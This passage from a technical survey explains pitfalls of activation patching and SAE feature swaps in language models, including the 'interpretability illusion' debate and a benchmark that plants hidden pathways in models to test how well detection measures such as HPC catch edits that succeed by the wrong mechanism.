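Swaps usually edit many features at once, and features that seem harmless separately can have an unexpected effect together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that patching several components can produce interaction effects among every pair and larger subset of them. Several changes can feed into the same later nonlinearity, so the effect of patching them together may not match the scores from patching them one at a time. The paper shows such an interaction in GPT-2 Small's circuit for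 sentences like the one about Mary and John.

For two components, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing the first − effect of changing the second

Suppose a neuron responds only to the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two features each add 0.6 to that input. Either feature alone produces no response, but together they produce a response of 0.2, so the interaction is 0.2. If a researcher triples both features, each adds 1.8. Each feature alone then produces a response of 0.8, and together they produce 2.6, so the interaction is 2.6 minus 1.6, or 1.0.

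In this example, the interaction grows fivefold when the strength triples. For small changes in a smooth function, the interaction between two components is roughly proportional to the product of their changes, so doubling both changes would quadruple it. The exact growth depends on the network, and a saturating nonlinearity could reduce it. But a feature that looks selective when edited alone at low strength might not be selective when edited as part of a large swap at high strength.

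Researchers can check this by measuring the swap's effects at several strengths and with parts of the feature group left out. If a weaker edit gives a smaller effect of the same kind, the result depends less on extreme activations. A side effect that appears only above a certain strength would suggest that the edit has crossed a threshold downstream.

### Separating the reconstruction from the edit

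When a researcher replaces an activation with its SAE reconstruction and also edits some of the features, the output can change because of the edit or the reconstruction. Comparing this run with the original model measures both effects together. A third run, with the reconstruction but without the edit, separates them.

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use this baseline to compare eight ways of learning features. Their own method, S2S, trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next. To steer a model towards positive sentiment, for example, they convert the activation at every layer into features z, add a steering vector v and convert the result back:

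z_new = z + αv

At α = 0, the model still runs on reconstructed activations, but nothing steers it. This gives two separate measurements:

reconstruction shift = KL(original output ‖ output at α = 0)

edit shift = KL(output at α = 0 ‖ output at α)

They adjusted α separately for each method until the edit shift reached a fixed budget, mainly 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Otherwise, a method could appear better at steering because the same α produced a larger edit. They then measured how much sentiment or truthfulness changed from each method's own α = 0 run. On GPT-2 Large, S2S changed the probability of positive sentiment by 0.197 on average, compared with 0.146 for a standard SAE at the same edit shift. S2S came first in 15 of 16 model-task combinations.

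When Kaneko and colleagues replaced the activation at just one layer with its reconstruction, the average output KL across eight models was 0.048 for S2S and 0.089 for the standard SAE. The standard SAE's shift from one layer was larger than the whole steering budget. The steering experiment reconstructs every layer, and the errors carry forward, so its total reconstruction shift is probably larger.

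The baseline separates the two effects but doesn't remove the reconstruction error, so the edit still acts on an altered model, which might respond differently from the original. An equal edit shift also doesn't mean equal divergence, since Kaneko and colleagues note that edits with the same output KL can move the residual stream in different ways. For a feature swap, measuring EMD as well as KL in all three runs would help.

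A researcher can avoid the reconstruction shift by keeping the SAE's error term, which is equivalent to adding only the difference between the edited and unedited reconstructions to the original activation:

h_new = h + reconstruction(z_new) − reconstruction(z)

The drawback is that any information about Texas in the error term stays as well.

### Keeping edits close to ordinary activations

The simplest way to avoid extreme values is to take every new value from a real run, as ordinary activation patching does. This limits the strength of the edit without tuning. But it requires a suitable source prompt, and the disc example shows that values from real runs can still combine into a state the model doesn't reach by itself.

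Such a combination can even produce the expected answer. Grant and colleagues consider a layer whose output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and suppose that h₁ and h₂ are always equal on ordinary inputs, so that they cancel. The target activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source produces (1, 3, 1, 1), with y = −1. The output matches the source exactly, although h₁ and h₂ play no part in the natural difference between the two inputs. Copying h₁ and h₂ together would preserve the balance and leave y at 1. The team considers exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, but the example is a reason to patch quantities together if they normally change together. That makes the combination more natural at the cost of a less specific edit.

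*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes removing a component by replacing its output with the constant that least harms task performance, instead of zero or an average. The paper reports theoretical and empirical advantages over other ablations for measuring a component's importance. Finding a constant for each component takes extra computation. The constant may still be unnatural, because it is chosen for performance rather than resemblance to ordinary activations. The method also can't replace Texas with California, since one constant chosen for the whole dataset carries no information about the intended state.

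The counterfactual latent (CL) loss deals with replacement more directly. While training DAS, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each edited activation ĥ towards a target h_CL:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The penalty's target is the average of natural activations in which every variable already has the value that the edit should produce. In the Llama-based model, a small weight on this penalty reduced earth mover's distance (EMD) without changing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty applied only to the trained subspaces replaced the usual distributed alignment search (DAS) objective. EMD along the relevant directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 percent with either objective.

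Lower divergence also went with higher accuracy on unfamiliar classes. Across 30 training runs, accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in EMD, and EMD accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy. But the runs also used different training objectives, so the correlation doesn't prove that divergence caused the errors.

The main difficulty with the CL loss is finding the targets. For the Llama-based model, the dataset contained few suitable examples, so the team had to generate a matching input for every edit. For an edit that puts Dallas in California, a natural example might exist only in hypothetical or mistaken text. The loss also works only with methods that train their directions, so it can't directly correct a swap that uses fixed SAE features and hand-picked strengths. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden pathway could still be active even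 when the distance is smaller.

Projection moves an edited activation to the closest point in a region that approximates ordinary activations. It works with any kind of edit because it is applied afterwards. The region can be the convex hull of the natural examples, which contains all their weighted averages, or a flat surface that local principal component analysis (PCA) fits through the nearest natural activations. Projection needs enough natural examples near the intended state, and it may undo part of the edit.

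In the network with three units, both kinds of projection move the first edited activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero and the network returns to class B. The second edited activation moves to the same point, so it also returns to B. Grant and colleagues take the first result as confirmation that the first edit had worked only because of divergence, but the second edit had worked through unit 1, as a natural A activation does. The network assigns the projected point to B even though it is halfway between the two natural A activations.

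The CL loss has the same weakness when its target averages over distinct groups of activations, because the average can fall where no natural activations lie, just as the average of points on a ring can fall in its empty centre. Moving the edited activation to the nearest natural example would avoid this. In a language model, though, that would mean copying an entire activation from another prompt, so the edit would no longer isolate the state.

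## How can a right answer reached by the wrong mechanism be detected?

Even with less divergence, an edit can succeed through a hidden pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how activation patching can cause this and calls the result an interpretability illusion. The patch changes the answer as if it had changed the concept, although the model doesn't normally use the patched direction for that concept.

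### A patch that creates its own pathway

Patching one prompt's activation into another along a single direction can change the answer only if the two activations differ along that direction and later layers respond to it. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can get these properties from two unrelated parts: a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which could affect the output but has the same value on all ordinary inputs. A patch along the sum of the two takes the difference in the disconnected part and writes half of it into the dormant part.

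Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
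| Patch h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch along an equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two inputs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. Patching along the mix splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The 2 in h₂ then adds 4 to the output, which gives the right answer even though h₃ still has its old value. Because h₂ is zero on every ordinary input, this is also a case of divergence, as Grant and colleagues point out.

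MLP layers have many disconnected directions, which have no effect on the layer's output. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. To check for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a direction and patch along the rest. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the disconnected part.

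They tried this on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using DAS to find a direction for which name comes first. They trained one direction in the MLP at layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and how often it made the model switch to the wrong name, as intended. A reduction above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

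| What the patch replaces | MLP: reduction | MLP: answers switched | Residual stream: reduction | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so "disconnected" there means that the three attention heads known to use this information ignore it.)

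The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the disconnected part, and replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Every update at a token position goes through the residual stream, so an earlier component can't bypass a patch there. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS in the residual stream and checking the result with further tests.

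They expect to find illusory directions in most MLPs that lie between two components of a circuit. Such an MLP receives the information the components exchange, so its neuron activations will usually differ between the two prompts, including along directions that have no effect. It can also write to almost any direction in the residual stream. Neither condition depends on what the MLP has learned. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that changed the answer, and its effect was even stronger.

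The illusion may also explain a finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that a common method for rewriting a fact in an MLP's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated these edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along one direction. Almost none of the effect remained after they removed the disconnected part of that direction, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

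### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed DAS accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so these researchers expect even a direction that the model uses to have a disconnected part. Removing that part could make a good direction look illusory.

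Wu and colleagues illustrate this with h₃ in the tiny network. Removing the part of h₃ that the output ignores, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would fail the test.

That figure depends on using the remainder at its original length of about 0.45, although the patching formula assumes a direction of length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling the remainder would make the problem worse, but patching along the rescaled remainder gives exactly 5, so h₃ passes. The mix of h₁ and h₂ also passes, because the output depends on only one combination of the three numbers and both remainders point along it. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one in this network, which still counts against it as a general criterion. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP's output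 has 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 percent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything, since DAS reached about 85 percent in their own study of a larger model. They add that the logit difference can shrink a lot without any change in behaviour. For example, it falls by about half when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. Makelov and colleagues prefer this measure because circuits often split a signal between several components, so a component that reliably removes half of the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

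Another objection applies to an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. When trained on one pair, DAS can succeed by finding any direction that makes the model give the second answer, so its success is little evidence of how the model stores facts. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

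The two groups still disagree about what the MLP direction represents. The MLP may have no role in the task, or it may contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, until the patch changes one of them. The mathematics allows both descriptions. In the tiny network, rotating the axes makes the mix of h₁ and h₂ look like the normal route. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is less likely, because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP between two communicating components, even one with random weights. Wu and colleagues consider such directions real facts about the network that interpretability methods should be able to find. Neither group had a language model in which they knew beforehand which successful patches used the wrong mechanism.

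### Planting pathways to create an answer key

In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such models by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model chooses between "are" and "is" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the pronoun task, it chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An edit succeeds if it switches the model to the other word.

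Each modified model has 24 extra units that read the input to one later MLP at the final token. A unit's activation is

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the MLP's input, u is a fixed direction, and b is a threshold slightly above the highest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore exactly zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers to them stay the same. An edit that pushes x past the threshold switches the unit on. For most pathways, going past it by one standard deviation of the ordinary values changes the logit difference by about 3. Half of the units read directions in which ordinary inputs vary a lot, so an edit can reach them by going too far in a normal direction. The other half read directions in which ordinary inputs hardly vary.

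Liu and Chen label an edit by running it once with the pathways on and once with them off. If the edited model outputs "she" with the pathways on but "he" with them off, the success depended on pathways the model never uses on the benchmark prompts. They call this a wrong-mechanism success. They call an edit pathway-dominated if the pathways contribute more than half of the winning word's lead.

The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output.

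| Family | Where the output goes | What happens to individual units |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | From the new units directly into the residual stream | Units that are normally inactive switch on |
| Hijack | Into one existing neuron | That neuron can leave its usual range |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Many neurons can leave their usual ranges |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each limited to its usual range | Every neuron has an ordinary value, but the combination is unusual |

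Checking one unit at a time reveals silent, hijack and distributed pathways. It misses in-range pathways because, as in the disc example, only the combination of unit values is unusual.

The study tests about 1.4 million edits across 928 combinations of model, task, layer, pathway family and random seed. The edits include full patches, additions of the average difference between two conditions, and several versions of DAS.

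### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Researchers can't switch off an unknown pathway in a normal model. Liu and Chen instead use Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), which tests whether the answer depends on later neurons leaving their usual ranges.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, ignoring the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end.
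2. Make the edit and record the model's answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the edit, but clamp the later neurons, meaning that any neuron outside its range for that answer moves to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive clamped inputs.
4. Record the new logit difference, LD_clamped, and calculate

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD| on ordinary prompts

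The sign is +1 or −1 depending on which word the edited model chose, so the numerator is how much of that word's lead clamping removes. The denominator is the size of a typical lead.

Suppose a typical lead is 4, and an edit gives "she" a lead of 5. If "she" still leads by 4.8 after clamping, HPC is 0.2/4 = 0.05, and the edit hardly depends on unusual activity. If "he" leads by 1 after clamping, the lead has changed by 6, and HPC is 6/4 = 1.5.

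HPC uses a typical lead as its unit, so it doesn't directly show whether the answer stays the same. An edit that takes the lead from 2 to −1 changes the answer but has an HPC of only 0.75, while one that takes it from 12 to 6 has an HPC of 1.5 without changing the answer. Reporting the clamped answer as well would be useful.

Harmless divergence gives an HPC of zero because it doesn't affect the later neurons. This is HPC's main advantage over measuring distance at the edited site. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each measure's threshold to catch 90 percent of the edits that used a hidden pathway. At that threshold, three distance measures also flagged 93 to 100 percent of harmless edits, while HPC flagged none.

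Clamping each neuron to its range can't directly reveal a pathway whose neurons all stay within their ranges. A second version, local HPC, therefore accounts for combinations of neurons. Before clamping, it moves each layer's activations to the nearest point on a flat surface fitted through the 30 most similar ordinary activations with the same answer. Both versions apply only to MLP neurons at the final token, so they don't cover pathways in attention or at earlier tokens.

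### Distance or clamping?

Liu and Chen compare the measures by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen other success, with ties counting as half. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the measure tends to give the wrong-mechanism success the lower score.

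The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models and two tasks, counting successful edits only.

| Measure | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a local PCA surface | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Local HPC | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

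Nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances never exceeded 0.62. On the pronoun task they stayed between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the other successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A small distance is therefore not evidence that a successful edit used the model's own mechanism.

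The same distances looked more useful when Liu and Chen included failed edits and tried to detect pathway-dominated edits, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84. A researcher who validated a distance measure on all edits could overestimate how well it works on successful edits, which are the ones people use as evidence.

This is a problem for tools that rely on distance. *reward-lens* flags a patch if it has a large Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the output barely changed and pernicious if the output changed a lot. A successful edit usually changes the output a lot, so its label depends almost entirely on distance. In Liu and Chen's tests, Mahalanobis distance ranged from fairly good to worse than guessing. They didn't test reward models, which the tool was built for, but its author also calls the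 check "a partial mitigation, not a solution".

Grant and colleagues proposed a check that measures effects as well as distance. It isolates the unusual part of an edited activation, adds that part to ordinary activations from other prompts and records the largest change in the output. Its AUROC was 0.57 to 0.87 for visible pathways and 0.23 to 0.59 for in-range pathways.

HPC did much better on visible pathways, partly because of how Liu and Chen built the benchmark. A silent unit's usual range is exactly zero, so clamping the unit is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how they defined the correct label. They describe the visible families as a sanity check and an upper bound on performance.

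The AUROCs also vary with how the results are combined and which hardware is used. When Liu and Chen pooled the GPT-2 pronoun edits across configurations, HPC scored 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 when they averaged the configurations' separate scores. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76. HPC's large advantage over nearest-neighbour distance is probably real, but small differences between methods mean little.

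In-range pathways are a better test because clamping doesn't simply switch them off. On the three larger models, HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Local HPC improved this to between 0.73 and 0.85 for the Pythia models and 0.85 for agreement in Qwen. For pronouns, it scored 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. The Qwen pronoun result is uncertain because only 6 of the 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score. No measure in the study detects in-range pathways reliably across models and tasks.

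### DAS often used the planted pathways

DAS was trained on the modified models, in which a shortcut is available. The table gives the percentage of its successes that were pathway-dominated for the three visible families.

| Model | Pronouns | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 47–76 |

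DAS nearly always selected a planted pathway for pronouns. It usually didn't for agreement in GPT-2, which Liu and Chen attribute to a stronger natural signal. DAS selected in-range pathways less often, and with these, 6 to 25 percent of its pronoun successes were pathway-dominated.

DAS can also activate a hidden pathway without being trained on it. Liu and Chen trained directions on the unmodified models, then applied them to the modified models at up to four times the normal strength. Visible pathways dominated in 31 to 77 percent of the pronoun successes. This setup is closer to a strong feature swap, which also uses fixed directions.

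Another test prevented DAS from using the 32 directions in which ordinary activations vary most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. If this removes the natural signal, DAS should fail. In GPT-2, DAS still switched 12 to 26 percent of the pronouns when visible pathways were present, and every success was pathway-dominated.

Liu and Chen then tried to steer DAS away from the pathways with an on-manifold penalty, where the "manifold" is the region that ordinary activations occupy. Unlike the CL loss, this penalty applies to the later MLP activations, pulling them towards those from ordinary runs with the intended answer. For visible pathways on GPT-2's pronoun task, it reduced the share of successes dominated by the pathway from 98.5–100 percent to 4.5–4.7 percent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, so the penalty mostly moved DAS to the natural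 mechanism.

The penalty was much less effective when DAS couldn't use the main directions. It reduced the number of successes, but 92 to 100 percent of the remaining ones were pathway-dominated. The experiment also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS didn't rely on them in these runs even without the penalty. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

### How common is this in unmodified models?

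Planted pathways can be used to test whether a detector works, but not to measure how often similar pathways arise during normal training. Liu and Chen therefore also ran HPC on the unmodified models, and for all but Pythia-1.4B they added sentences like the one about Mary and John. They looked for successful edits with an HPC above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical lead.

With full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8 percent of successes exceeded this threshold in any model and task. DAS successes also rarely exceeded it when the search excluded the direction DAS would normally find and the most variable directions of the activation. In Pythia-6.9B, excluding only the most variable direction let DAS switch 24 to 33 percent of answers. None of the 2,232 successes across all of that model's restricted runs with this setting had an HPC above 1.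 The natural signal probably extends beyond a few main directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that success in an unexpected direction is not necessarily an illusion.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns had an HPC above 1. Excluding four directions gave similar results. All of these cases came from edits at the final token after layer 20, where ordinary DAS produced only 2 such cases in 808 successes. In some of these cases, clamping removed about six times a typical lead. The neurons involved are often active on ordinary prompts, but the edit had pushed them beyond their usual range.

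These edits were also 2.5 to 7 times further from ordinary activations than full patches at the same site, so a distance measure would probably have flagged them too. About half still exceeded the threshold under local HPC. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because nobody knows which mechanism produced the answers. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, as in self-repair, which could make an edit seem more dependent on unusual activity than it is. Restricted DAS succeeded rarely, switching only about 6 percent of agreement answers in these runs.

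Finding almost no other cases is evidence only about visible pathways. In the modified models, checking for an HPC above 1 detected 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6 percent of those through in-range pathways. At a 2.6 percent detection rate, if 30 percent of all successes in an unmodified model used in-range pathways, the check would flag only about 0.8 percent of all successes. The check also skipped every second MLP layer in the two largest models.

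### Using the test on a feature swap

Liu and Chen did not test swaps of SAE or transcoder features, so we can't tell from their percentages how often such swaps use the wrong mechanism. Swapping fixed, labelled features avoids the risk that training finds a shortcut, but it adds another risk because it often uses extreme strengths.

A researcher could in principle apply HPC to the Dallas prompt. They would collect ordinary prompts that the model completes with "Sacramento" and record the range of each later neuron's activation on them. They would then run the swap with those neurons clamped to their recorded ranges. If "Sacramento" kept most of its lead over the other capitals, the answer would be unlikely to depend on single neurons leaving their usual ranges. To check whether the ranges are too narrow, the researcher could run the clamp on new, unedited prompts about Sacramento, which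 it should hardly affect.

The ranges would be harder to estimate than in Liu and Chen's tasks, where thousands of prompt pairs shared the same two answers. They could also miss a wrong mechanism if the swap changes features at the word "Dallas", because attention then has to carry the effect to the end of the prompt. An unusual step at "Dallas" or in that attention could still produce the answer while every neuron at the final token stayed within its range.
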